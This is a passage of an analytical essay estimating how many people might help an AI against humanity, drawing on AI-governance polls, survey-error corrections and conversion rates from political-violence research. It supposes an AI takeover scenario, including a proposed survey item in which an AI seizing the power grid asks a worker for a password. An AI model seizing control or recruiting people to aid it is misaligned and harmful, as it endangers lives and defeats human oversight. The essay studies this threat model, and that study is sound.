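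Later surveys by the same university had mixed results. In 2024, 34% of young Europeans said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”*. But in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, 90% of respondents preferred a human boss to a flawless AI. People may be more willing to give a machine power over a parliament they rarely think about than over their own working day.

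### Keeping a human involved

In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 US adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. This premise addresses the most obvious objection to relying on AI, that it makes mistakes. Only 3% would rely solely on the AI, 14% would rely solely on a human, and 81% wanted both. The share choosing the AI alone was similar among young people, at 2% of Generation Z and 4% of millennials.

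The 81% aren't necessarily suspicious of AI. In the question, the AI was better than a human, but an AI and a human together might have been better still, and respondents didn't have to pay for the second reader. A safe middle option like this attracts many people who would choose AI if they had to pick one or the other. The 3.7% from Global Dialogues comes from a question with a similar option, whereas Rasmussen's questions had none. Part of the gap between 3% and 41% therefore comes from the different options people were given.

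But a missing middle option can't explain all of it. Quinnipiac also asked whether people would be willing to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, assigning tasks and setting their schedule. That question had no middle option either, and only 15% were willing. The share was 18% among Generation Z and 19% among millennials, both less than half the share of Rasmussen's young voters who would hand most public policy to AI.

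Across the polls, support falls as the question moves from advice to authority, and it falls furthest when no human could overrule the AI. In the sixth Global Dialogues round, for example, the same people answered both kinds of question. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. Yet around eight in ten wanted an AI that handled money, medical actions or family logistics to ask permission before acting, even if that made it slower. At least 18% of the sample must have given both answers, so nearly half of those who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, and possibly almost all of them, wanted it to ask permission first.

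People's comfort with AI depends on the type of decision as well as on whether the AI advises or has authority. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans, about six in ten Republicans and Democrats, and slightly more independents, were uncomfortable with a chatbot helping them decide how to vote. Yet 77% of Europeans in the 2024 IE survey supported using AI to manage city traffic, which involves real control. Most people seem willing to let a machine run something narrow and technical, but reluctant to involve it in a choice they see as their own.

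### A protest or a real wish

Several people behind these polls interpret support for AI rule as a protest against politicians. Diego Rubio, who directed IE's research centre in 2019, linked it to growing mistrust of governments. Oscar Jonsson, the centre's academic director in 2021, pointed to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Kendal attributes it to young voters seeing institutions as so broken that AI could hardly do worse. If they are right, respondents wanted an alternative to current politicians rather than AI in particular, and might have supported a panel of judges or citizens chosen by lottery just as much if the pollsters had offered it.

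The ninth round of Global Dialogues gives the protest reading some support. Nearly half of participants said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. When offered help taking part, most wanted it, and few wanted to hand the decision over. The protest reading would also explain why Rasmussen's figures barely fall from the question on policy to the one on armies, since a respondent angry at the whole system has little reason to distinguish between its parts.

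Some evidence also suggests a real preference for machines. CleanTechnica reports that when the Collective Intelligence Project asked who would weigh people's interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, almost 40% chose an AI system and about 31% chose a person. Because the alternative was a person rather than a politician, anger at politicians can't easily explain the answer. The share who think AI could decide better has held steady at 37%, which is hard to attribute to a passing mood. Some governments are already experimenting with giving AI a role in government. Project Liberty notes that Albania appointed a chatbot named Diella as a minister in 2025.

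The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) finds that people who trust public institutions tend to be more optimistic about government use of AI. This counts against the idea that support for AI in government is mainly a protest, since protest support should be strongest among people who distrust institutions. The evidence is not decisive, because a government that uses AI is still run by people, and someone who trusts officials may trust them to keep the software under control. Someone who wants to get rid of the officials might answer quite differently.

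The data probably include both people protesting against the establishment and people who sincerely think a machine would rule better. The protesters matter less for an estimate of committed supporters, because an AI that took power would become the new establishment and the new target of their anger. They could still help vote it into office. The sincere believers are more likely to stay loyal, at least while the AI governs well.

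### Why wanting AI rule is different from siding with an AI

Nobody in these polls agreed to help an AI act against people. The respondents considered proposals for an AI that works for the public. Global Dialogues asked participants whether AI could make better decisions "on their behalf", and Rasmussen told its respondents that AI command of the armies was meant to save lives. If the same respondents learned that the AI was harming people in general, most would lose their reason for supporting it.

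The polls also describe a transfer of power by consent. Supporting a proposal to revise the Constitution is very different from helping a machine overthrow it, and answering a pollster requires no sacrifice. On the five levels of support, trust in a chatbot is at most level 1, and a wish for AI government is level 2, even among Rasmussen's strong supporters.

The exception is a committed supporter, someone who wants AI rule so much that they would help impose it on people who refuse. Everyone in this group wants AI rule, so the group can be no larger than the share of people who want it.

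Rasmussen's 41% is too high for that ceiling, because it includes people who only "somewhat" support a lawful reform after hearing an argument for it. Strong support, at 15% to 20%, is a better ceiling, though it applies to young American voters. The figure for all adults is probably lower, since support for AI control of the militaries was 40% among voters aged 18 to 24 but 30% among those aged 35 to 39. Some of these people presumably also believe that AI is sentient, so adding this ceiling to the one for sympathy would count them twice.

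The 3.7% is a better guide to how many people would choose an AI as their decision-maker when they have other options, but it is less reliable as an upper limit. It comes from a young, online sample and a question about community affairs, and some people who would reject AI in their neighbourhood might accept it in national government. Only about 41 of the 1,103 participants chose AI, so random clicking could account for a good part of that number.

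## Correcting survey figures for careless answers, and asking a better question

Suppose one American in a thousand would help an AI against people, and a pollster puts the question to 1,000 adults. One of them sincerely says yes. If 2% of the other 999 also tick yes, because they are rushing, joking or have misread the question, the poll will show about 21 supporters instead of one. The count is inflated because nearly everyone's honest answer is no, so almost every mistake adds a yes. In an election poll, mistaken votes for one candidate tend to cancel mistaken votes for the other.

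Epidemiologists met the same problem with antibody tests during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) gives an example in which 1% of a population has antibodies, and a test detects all of them but also gives a positive result for 1% of everyone else. Nearly 2% of people then test positive, about twice the true share. In *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, Toulis (2020) examined data from Santa Clara, California, where 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. Earlier checks on 401 samples known to contain no antibodies had produced 2 positives, or 0.5%. With so few checks, though, the test's false positive rate could have been as high as 1.8%, and a rate of 1.5% would have been enough to produce all 50 positives. Toulis concluded that the data were consistent with anywhere from 0% to 2% of people having been infected.

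Statisticians call this kind of error rate the *false-positive rate*. Among people who don't hold an attitude, it is the share whom a survey records as holding it. A laboratory can estimate the rate by testing blood taken before the disease existed, and a pollster can estimate it roughly by asking people whether they have done things that nobody has done.

### Impossible answers in opt-in polls

In November 2024, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 11,114 adults from an online opt-in panel about things that almost none of them could have done. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that 10% said they had visited the International Space Station and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, though only two were ever built. Another 9% claimed payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 6% said they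 used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. In all, 18% gave at least one of these answers.

A yes-or-no question on an opt-in panel can produce 6% to 10% agreement with something that is true of practically nobody. If an unscreened poll of such a panel finds that 8% of Americans would help an AI take over, that is what we would expect to see if the real number were zero.

Answers from younger respondents deserve more suspicion. In an earlier experiment, Pew Research Center (2024) found that 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Many of them probably weren't under 30 either, since people who take surveys for the rewards may claim to belong to groups that researchers are looking for. In another organisation's opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question, with identical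 wording, to its own probability panel, 3% of that age group agreed, so about 17 of the 20 points seem to have come from how the other poll recruited its respondents.

Dropping everyone who fails a trap question helps a good deal. Before any screening in the 2024 survey, 7% of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. After Mercer removed respondents who failed a trap question, 1% did. In an earlier Pew study, between 1% and 2% of respondents on probability panels said yes to most of a similar list.

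But some careless respondents remained. People who aren't paying attention tend to choose answers near the top of the list, and Mercer found that this effect averaged 7 points before screening and 3 points afterwards. Keeping only the people who matched a record in a national voter file made the problem worse. The share saying yes to almost everything rose to 12%, because many careful respondents had refused to give their names and addresses. A pollster asking people whether they would commit crimes for an AI would have even more reason not to ask for names.

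Careless answers can make a behavior appear in survey results when nobody is doing it. In 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported from an opt-in survey that 4% of Americans had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent Covid-19. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with nearly 1,300 people and added trap questions, such as whether respondents ever ate concrete for its iron. They also asked anyone who reported a dangerous practice whether they had really done it or had ticked the box by mistake. Every report of swallowing household cleaners came from someone who had failed one of the checks. Litman and several co-authors work for CloudResearch, which sells a screening service, so they had an interest in showing that screening matters, but results from Pew, which doesn't sell one, point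 the same way.

Random sampling doesn't fully protect a survey from false answers. Litman and colleagues describe a long-running US study of adolescents in which 253 people reported having used an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers who later met them in person could confirm only 2 of those reports.

### Support for political violence

The closest precedent for a poll on siding with an AI is research on support for political violence, which is also rare, illegal and easy to endorse in a survey. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) reported four experiments run in 2021 with about 4,900 Democrats and Republicans. Earlier published estimates of support had a median of 18.5%, while their own had a median of 2.9%.

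Earlier surveys asked whether violence was justified in general and offered five answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted the upper four answers as support, so someone clicking at random had a four in five chance of being counted as a supporter. If 31% of a sample clicked at random and nobody in it supported violence, the survey would still show about 25% support.

Westwood and colleagues asked about a specific crime instead. In one experiment, participants read about a driver who hit members of the opposing party, and in two others, about a politically motivated murder. They then said whether the suspect was justified, whether they supported the act, and whether the suspect should face charges. To check who was paying attention, the researchers also asked which state the crime happened in, which the story mentioned more than once. In the driver experiment, 31% got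 this wrong. Of those people, 38% called the attack justified, compared with 12% of those who remembered the state. For the first murder story, the figures were 34% and 4%. When participants had only two answers to choose from, the inattentive ones split almost evenly between them, as they would if they were answering at random.

Changing the question seems to have mattered more than removing careless respondents. Westwood and colleagues also asked their participants the older general question, with a neutral midpoint added. In the largest experiment, 23% supported violence on that question, and 19% did after the researchers excluded everyone who had forgotten the state. Support among attentive people fell to about 3% only when the question was about a particular murder. A survey that asks in general terms whether people would "side with AI" could therefore give a badly inflated number even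 if every respondent read it carefully.

The political scientists Kalmoe and Mason, whose question Westwood and colleagues had criticised, replied four months later in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. They agreed that truly inattentive people should be excluded, but objected that forgetting the name of a state in a 100-word story doesn't prove inattention. They pointed out that the appendix to Westwood and colleagues' article mixed up the states. Aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to approve of violence, so the check may exclude sincere supporters. Kalmoe and Mason also doubted that there is one true level of support. In their own surveys, the share giving a violent answer ranged from 1% who said they had been physically aggressive over politics to 80% who approved of the American Revolution.

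In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues responded that they hadn't simply discarded inattentive participants. They had also calculated the possible range of overall support, treating those participants' real views as unknown. For the murder question in the largest experiment, the range among attentive participants was 1.8% to 4.2%. If anywhere from none to all of the inattentive participants supported the murder, the range for everyone was 0.9% to 25%. If at most 20% of them did, it was 0.9% to 6.9%. They added that the academic group Bright Line Watch had reached similar results with a different attention check.

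The data better support Westwood and colleagues here, but Kalmoe and Mason's objection would be harder to answer for something rarer. Suppose 18% of a sample fails the checks, and 0.1% of the careful respondents and 2% of the careless ones would truly help an AI. The share in the whole sample would then be 0.44% (0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 2), and four in five of those supporters would be among the respondents the pollster excluded. Someone willing to wreck a data centre for an AI might plausibly also answer surveys carelessly.

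Later research has produced similarly low figures for political violence. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a large survey that also asked about specific acts, found 3% support for assault, 2.4% for arson, 1.9% for assault with a deadly weapon and 1.7% for murder. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State University, describes a study in which Ryan Kennedy had an AI interviewer ask people what they had meant by their answers. Most who had said that force or violence could be justified were thinking of legal pressure, the military acting as police, or struggles in other countries. When people were asked directly about current violence in the US, about 3% were in favour.

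Nobody knows how much of that last 2% or 3% is real. It may be close to the lowest figure that ordinary surveys can give for any extreme act, since a few people will always misread the question, joke or click the wrong box. A well-made poll on helping an AI would probably also give a figure of 1% to 3%, whether the true share was 1% or one in a million.

### Correcting the 3.7%

If we know how often a survey makes mistakes, we can estimate the true share from the observed one. Call the true share p, the false-positive rate f, and the share of real holders whom the survey misses m. The people recorded as holding the view are the real holders it catches, plus the others it counts by mistake:

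q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. It is simple, but researchers often leave it out. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates* (2025) covers 314 studies of Covid-19 antibodies, about three quarters of which made no correction for test errors.

In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, 3.7% of participants chose to have an AI make community decisions on their behalf. The table shows what the true share would be at several false-positive rates if the survey missed either 10% or 50% of the people who really wanted this.

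| False-positive rate (f) | True share if m = 10% | True share if m = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 3% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 4% | below zero | below zero |

With f at 2% and m at 10%, for example, the calculation is (3.7 − 2) / 0.88, or 1.9%. If the result is negative, careless answers alone would have produced more than the 3.7% who chose AI, so the data can't rule out that nobody sincerely wanted this.

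All these values of f and m are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for that survey, but they aren't extreme. If the question had five answers and careless people chose among them at random, f would be a fifth of the share of careless people, so it would be 2% if only 10% of people were careless. If 18% were careless, which is the share who failed Pew's traps, f would be 3.6% and the correction would leave almost nothing. Participants on Prolific, where the Collective Intelligence Project found its sample, may be more careful than that. But careless people don't always choose at random. Mercer found that those who said yes to nearly everything also claimed far more often than other people to have voted for Donald Trump, who had just won. Similar respondents in an earlier study had favoured Joe Biden, so these people may have been naming the winner.

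Chance adds further uncertainty. Only about 41 people chose AI, so even a perfect survey of the same size could easily have produced a figure anywhere from 2.6% to 4.8%. If f is 2% and m is 10%, that range corresponds to a true share of 0.7% to 3.2%.

We can also apply the correction to the ceilings from the sentience surveys, where 17% of one sample and 11% of the other thought sentient AI already existed. Suppose 18% of respondents were careless and split evenly between "yes", "no" and "not sure". Then f is 6%, and with m at 10% the two figures fall to about 13% and 6%. If the researchers had already removed some careless respondents, the true figures would be closer to the original ones.

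A difference in carelessness could account for the whole gap between the two samples. If f is 8% in the main sample and 1% on Prolific, both corrected figures are 11%. But an f of 8% would require many careless people, about a quarter of the main sample if they chose at random.

The correction barely changes large figures. In the Rasmussen and Heartland poll, 41% of young voters would hand most policy to AI. With f at 6% and m at 10%, that becomes 42%, because the survey missed slightly more real supporters than it falsely counted. If that figure is too high, the poll's loaded wording is a more likely reason than random clicking.

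### People who hide their support

The opposite error is that real supporters say no. Someone who plans to help an AI commit a crime has an obvious reason not to tell a pollster. Trap questions can't show how often this happens, because the liars may answer everything else carefully. To measure m, a researcher would need a group of known supporters.

Concealment could make a survey's figure much too low. If nine supporters in ten lie and there are no false positives, the true share is 1% when the survey finds 0.1%. But if careless answers alone could account for the survey's figure, so that f is as large as q, the corrected share is zero for any value of m, unless we assume that nearly every supporter lies.

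Westwood and colleagues found some evidence that a general wish to look good doesn't explain their low figures for support for political violence. They gave participants a standard questionnaire that measures how much a person tries to appear virtuous, and people with high scores didn't report less support for violence. The finding is weaker evidence about whether people hide their support because they fear the police.

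People now lose little by expressing sympathy for an AI takeover in a survey, since the takeover is hypothetical and the survey is anonymous. De Garis expressed something close to it in print, under his own name. An engineer who guards a powerful AI system has more to lose from a frank answer, and would presumably suspect that an "anonymous" survey at work wasn't anonymous. So people probably hide their sympathy most often in the jobs where a single supporter could do the most harm. Others may hide theirs by refusing to take surveys, and we can't count them by applying a formula to the answers of people who took part.

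People also exaggerate. Kennedy suspects that respondents are less inhibited online and more readily endorse extreme positions. Westwood and colleagues looked for trolls, people who give outrageous answers for fun, by asking about shark bites, which are so rare that a higher share than expected must include liars. They flagged 2.7% of their largest sample. A third of those people had passed the attention check, so such checks won't catch everybody who is joking. Robot uprisings are a popular subject for jokes, and 2.7% is not much less than 3.7%.

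### A better question

Recent polls ask people how afraid of AI they are, but still don't ask whether they would side with it against humans. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 27% who didn't report concern can't be used to estimate how many people would side with an AI, because most of them presumably think the danger isn't real, and that doesn't show which side they would take.

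Westwood and colleagues recommend asking about specific acts of varying severity, and comparing the answers with support for the same acts when politics isn't involved. A question about AI could follow the same advice. For example:

"An AI system is trying to take control of the country's electricity supply. Nearly everyone opposes this, and people will die if it succeeds. The AI tells you all this and asks you for a password from your workplace. If you hand it over, you will probably go to prison. What would you do?"

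The answers could be to hand over the password, to refuse, to refuse and warn someone, or "don't know". This wording covers everything in the definition of a committed supporter except the motive. A follow-up question could ask about motive, since someone who wants the power cut off for their own reasons isn't siding with the AI. Milder versions of the question could ask about lawful help, such as paying for the AI's computers, to separate level 4 from level 5.

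A random half of the sample should get the same story with a foreign government or a criminal gang in place of the AI. If as many people would give the password to a gang as to an AI, the survey mostly measures willingness to commit sabotage, or carelessness, rather than loyalty to AI. Westwood and colleagues' experiment with the driver made a similar comparison. In it, 21.1% called the attack justified when it was political and 20.6% when it wasn't, so the political motive made almost no difference.

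Only one of this question's four possible answers counts as support, so a random click has a 25% chance of producing a false supporter, compared with 80% on the older scale for political violence. "Don't know" gives people who haven't thought about the matter an answer that fits. Trap questions should use the same format, and the pollster should publish results both with and without the people who fail them, because of Kalmoe and Mason's objection.

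Anyone who chooses to help the AI should then be asked whether they meant it, with a question like the one Litman and colleagues used. Some sincere supporters will take the chance to back out, though, which raises m. IDEA also reports that the follow-up conversations in Kennedy's study seemed to change people's opinions as well as clarify them. A human interviewer or a plain written question might be safer for this subject than an AI interviewer, which some respondents would try to please or provoke.

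All of this should run on a probability panel. Suppose 2% of such a panel is careless, and the traps remove six in seven of them, as they did with the people who said yes to almost everything in Pew's survey. About 0.3% of the sample would still be careless, and if a quarter of them clicked on the answer that helps the AI, f would be 0.07%. That is much lower than the rates in the table above, but it still means about two false supporters among 3,000 people.

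### How many people a survey would need

Suppose the second question removes those two, and none of 3,000 careful respondents would help the AI. The true share could still be above zero, because the survey may have missed the few supporters by chance. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper confidence limit when a survey finds none. For 3,000 people, that limit is 0.1%.

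That limit would be far lower than any poll supports today, but 0.1% of American adults is still about 265,000 people. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a pollster would need 30,000 sound answers, none from a supporter. The limit also covers only people who would answer truthfully. If half of all supporters lie, it doubles to 0.2%. If the pollster can't tell whether the two doubtful answers are sincere and keeps them in, the limit is also about 0.2%, even if no one lies.

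It is even harder to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough. To correct a figure of around 2% to within a tenth of a percentage point, researchers would have to measure f just as precisely, which takes about 75,000 answers from people who certainly don't hold the view. Even then, a rate measured with a question about icebreakers might not apply to a question about robots. It is better to design a survey that produces very few errors than to subtract many afterwards.

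Researchers who worry that people will hide their views sometimes use a *list experiment*, which lets people admit to something without anyone knowing that they did. Half the sample sees a list of, say, four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.05, about 5% of people must hold the sensitive view.

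Protecting privacy this way adds a lot of random variation, because people also differ in their responses to the harmless statements, which have nothing to do with AI. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 4.5 percentage points. A true share of 0.1% would be far too small to detect. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 percentage points would require four million people in total.

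Careless respondents also distort list experiments. Someone who picks a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so if 5% of people did this, the experiment would show 2.5% support where there was none. For an attitude this rare, a direct anonymous question is better, even though some supporters will lie.

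## Estimating how many people with an extreme opinion act on it

Estimating the number of committed supporters requires a *conversion rate*, the share of people holding an opinion who act on it. Nobody can measure this rate for AI yet, because nobody has had to choose between an AI and everyone else. For other causes, we can calculate it by dividing the number of people who acted by the number who told a pollster they approved. Usually, fewer than one in several hundred supporters break the law for a cause, and perhaps one in thirty help it lawfully.

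### Two pyramids

*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) sorts people into two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. At the bottom of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, who believe in the cause but don't justify violence for it, then people who do, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to use violence themselves. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through activists, who stay within the law, and radicals, who break it, to terrorists, who attack civilians.

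In these terms, the first three levels of support for an AI are opinions, and levels 4 and 5 are actions.

Earlier theories treated radicalisation as a staircase, on which a person first comes to justify terrorism and then joins a terrorist group. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that people often skip steps, and that many act without holding the radical opinion. Some follow a friend or lover into a group, some want status, and some are drawn in through a series of small favours. A conversion rate applies only to people who hold the opinion, so it leaves out these people, as well as anyone who helps an AI purely out of love for it.

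Lawful and unlawful help also need separate rates. When the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko developed a questionnaire about people's intentions, they found that willingness to campaign legally and willingness to break the law were distinct traits. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) still treats them as distinct. It also describes a comparison of 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals, in which the radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest. Campaigning is therefore not always a step towards violence.

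McCauley and Moskalenko's rule of thumb is that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls from the years before 2017, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That was about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had acted. Five hundred out of 50,000 would be 1%, so the share who acted was probably lower than the rule suggests.

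*QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021) gives two more examples. About 3% of US Muslims agreed that jihad was a personal moral duty, and fewer than 100 were associated with terrorism from 2016 to 2018. The article puts the 3% at 75,000 people, but 3% of 2.15 million adults is about 65,000. The lower number implies that at most about 1 in 650 acted over those three years. The other example is QAnon, a conspiracy theory that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control governments. In a 2020 poll, 17% of Americans endorsed its central claim, which the article equates to 36 million adults. By late February 2021, 56 QAnon followers, or about 1 in 640,000 of those adults, had committed an ideologically motivated crime, including those who broke into the US Capitol that January.

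One rate is about a thousand times the other, probably in large part because the opinions differ so much in strength. People who feel a duty to fight have already accepted that they should act, while people who tell a pollster they believe QAnon's claim that a cabal runs the world may never have considered acting on it. Believing that an AI is sentient is more like believing the QAnon claim, while saying that one would help an AI in a fight is closer to feeling a duty to fight.

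Neither number is precise. In one of the polls behind the 3%, about six of the 211 respondents expressed the extreme opinion, and a few careless answers could have doubled that count.

### Willingness and attacks in 2025

The best current data on opinion come from a yearly survey by researchers at the University of California, Davis. In May and June 2025 they questioned 8,248 members of a probability panel, 90% of those they invited. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.6% of them thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims.

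That number is so high partly because respondents had 20 chances to say yes. When asked about violence for a political aim "in general", only 2.5% called it usually or always justified. If each of the 20 questions had a false-positive rate of 1%, and the errors were independent, 18% of people (1 − 0.99²⁰) would endorse violence at least once by mistake. The real effect is probably smaller, because the same careless people tend to make many of the errors. Some respondents may also have had lawful force in mind for several of the aims, such as reinforcing the police or stopping illegal immigration.

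The researchers then asked people who thought violence was at least sometimes justified what they would do themselves. Of the whole sample, 2.7% were very or completely willing to damage property for a political aim, 2.4% to threaten someone, 1.8% to injure someone, and 1.8% to kill someone. As many people said they would kill as injure, which is odd, and some of them were probably choosing the top answer every time. If the answers were accurate, 1.8% of the 267 million US adults, or 4.8 million people, would be willing to kill.

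Far fewer people tried. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) identified 92 suspects in 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots that showed signs of extremism, online radicalisation or violent grievance. Dividing 92 by 4.8 million gives about 1 in 52,000. The true rate for political killing was probably lower, since only 19 of the 74 incidents had a clear ideological motive. Also, about a fifth of the suspects were under 18, so a survey of adults couldn't have included them.

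Over a longer period, political killing is even rarer. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* lists 208 terrorists who killed someone on US soil between 1975 and 2025, including the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. That is an average of four killers a year, or one a year for every 1.2 million people who now say they would kill.

One issue allows a closer match between opinion and act. Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, report from the same survey that 2.1% of adults were very or completely willing to use violence that year to support the government's enforcement of its policies, and 2.7%, or 7.1 million people, to oppose it. Zoschak and Keneally describe three attacks in 2025 on immigration enforcement staff or buildings, with 13 suspects in all, 11 of them in a single attack in Texas. That is about one suspect for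 every 550,000 people who said they were willing to use violence to oppose enforcement. START's *August News* (2026), a newsletter from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, gives a broader count of 125 terrorism events in 2025 that targeted government personnel or facilities, or one event for every 57,000 such people. START's database includes failed and foiled attacks, and some of the plots it covers aimed only at property.

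Threats are much more common than attacks, presumably because they take little effort. FOX 5 DC's *Capitol Police* (2026) reports that the police force protecting the US Congress handled 14,938 cases of threats against members, their families and staff in 2025. If each case involved a different American adult, that would be 1 in 430 of the 6.4 million who were willing to threaten someone. Few people who make threats face federal charges. *Understanding Threats to Public Officials* (Simi, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found 133 federal cases over threats to any kind of public official in 2025, a record.

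| Stated opinion (US adults, 2025) | People | Recorded acts in 2025 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence is justified for at least one aim | 95 million | 92 suspects in attacks and plots | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Willing to use violence against government enforcement | 7.1 million | 13 suspects in attacks on immigration enforcement | 1 in 550,000 |
| Willing to kill | 4.8 million | 92 suspects in attacks and plots | 1 in 52,000 |
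| Willing to threaten | 6.4 million | 133 federal cases | 1 in 48,000 |
| Willing to threaten | 6.4 million | 14,938 Capitol Police cases | 1 in 430 |

### Why the recorded rates may be too low

Careless answers make conversion rates look lower than they are, because they add to the number of people who hold the opinion but not to the number who act. If nine in ten of the 4.8 million didn't mean their answer, the rate for attacks and plots rises from 1 in 52,000 to about 1 in 5,200. The error matters less when the rate is applied to another survey with a similar share of careless answers, because the two errors cancel out. But multiplying the corrected rate by the uncorrected count from such a survey about AI would give a number ten times too high.

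The recorded rates are also too low because some acts go undetected. If the authorities detect a share d of all acts, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by d. For political murders d must be close to 1, because murders rarely go unnoticed. It is lower for threats, which victims may ignore, and could be very low for quietly copying a file for an AI. If investigators detected only one such act in 20, the true rate would be 20 times the recorded one.

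The rates in the table also cover a single year. If people kept the same opinions for ten years and different people acted each year, the ten-year rate would be about ten times as high. An AI trying to take over might ask for everyone's help within a few weeks, so it's unclear which period is the right comparison.

The survey's wording may matter even more. Wintemute and colleagues asked what people would do "in a situation where" they thought violence was justified. Many of the 4.8 million may sincerely be willing to kill but believe no such situation has arisen. Their inaction in 2025 doesn't show that they would stay inactive in a real crisis, such as an AI takeover.

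### Equal rights for animals

Animal rights make a useful comparison because the cause also starts from the moral status of nonhuman beings. A 2015 Gallup poll found that 32% of Americans thought animals should have the same rights as people. In 2023, Gallup found that 1% were vegan and another 4% were vegetarian. Even if every vegan believed in equal rights, only about 3% of people with that belief (1/32) would have given up animal products. Adding the vegetarians raises the share to 16% (5/32), which is too high because many people avoid meat for their health or religion.

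Changing one's diet is lawful and requires some sacrifice, but it isn't quite the same as helping a cause. The number of campaigners would be a better comparison, but it is hard to find. The animal-rights organisation PETA, for example, counts members and supporters together, so its total of several million doesn't show how many people do any work for it.

Few people who support equal rights for animals break the law for that cause. John Lewis, an FBI official, told the US Senate in 2005 that animal-rights and environmental extremists had claimed responsibility for more than 1,200 crimes between January 1990 and June 2004, or about 83 a year. In Gallup's 2003 and 2008 polls, 25% of Americans supported equal rights for animals, or about 54 million adults in 2003. That is one claimed crime a year for every 650,000 supporters, almost the same as the rate for QAnon. The number of people involved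 is uncertain, because one activist can commit many crimes and several can commit one together.

In the 2025 survey by Wintemute and colleagues, 11.9% of respondents said that violence was usually or always justified to protect animals' rights, a larger share than said so about women's reproductive rights. That is about 32 million adults, yet animal rights doesn't appear among the motives that Zoschak and Keneally identified for that year's attacks and plots. Perhaps many respondents were picturing someone pulling a man away from a dog he was beating. People who sympathize with an AI could give equally misleading answers if they imagine rescuing a helpless machine from a cruel owner.

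### Joining a group

Joining an extremist group takes more commitment than approving of it, though it is usually legal. *Approval of extreme right-wing organizations and social movements* (Wintemute, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2022 wave of the same long-running survey, which asked about eight right-wing groups and movements, including the Proud Boys and the white supremacy movement. Across all eight, 1.4% of adults strongly approved, or about 3.6 million people. The article cites estimates of 75,000 to 100,000 people active in the white supremacy movement and 6,000 to 35,000 in the Proud Boys. These estimates equal 2% to 3% of the 3.6 million figure for the movement and 0.2% to 1% for the Proud Boys.

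These rates are rough, because someone can belong to one group without strongly approving of the other seven. Membership can also go beyond lawful help, since the Proud Boys require an act of violence for full membership. Still, the rates are far higher than those for attacks, and the 2% to 3% is close to the estimate for veganism.

Strong approval was also a good predictor of stated willingness to act, even though most people never act on their opinions. Among the strong approvers, 29% were very or completely willing to kill for a political aim, compared with 0.9% of people who didn't approve of the groups at all. But only 77 respondents were strong approvers, and some of them may have chosen the most extreme answer to every question.

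### Ranges for an AI

A reasonable estimate is that 0.2% to 15% of the people who say they would back an AI in a conflict would give it lawful help, with 3% as a middle value. The bottom of the range comes from the lowest estimate for the Proud Boys. The top is close to the combined figure for vegans and vegetarians, and fits easy acts such as sharing an AI's appeal. The share who would pay for its computers every month would probably be nearer the bottom.

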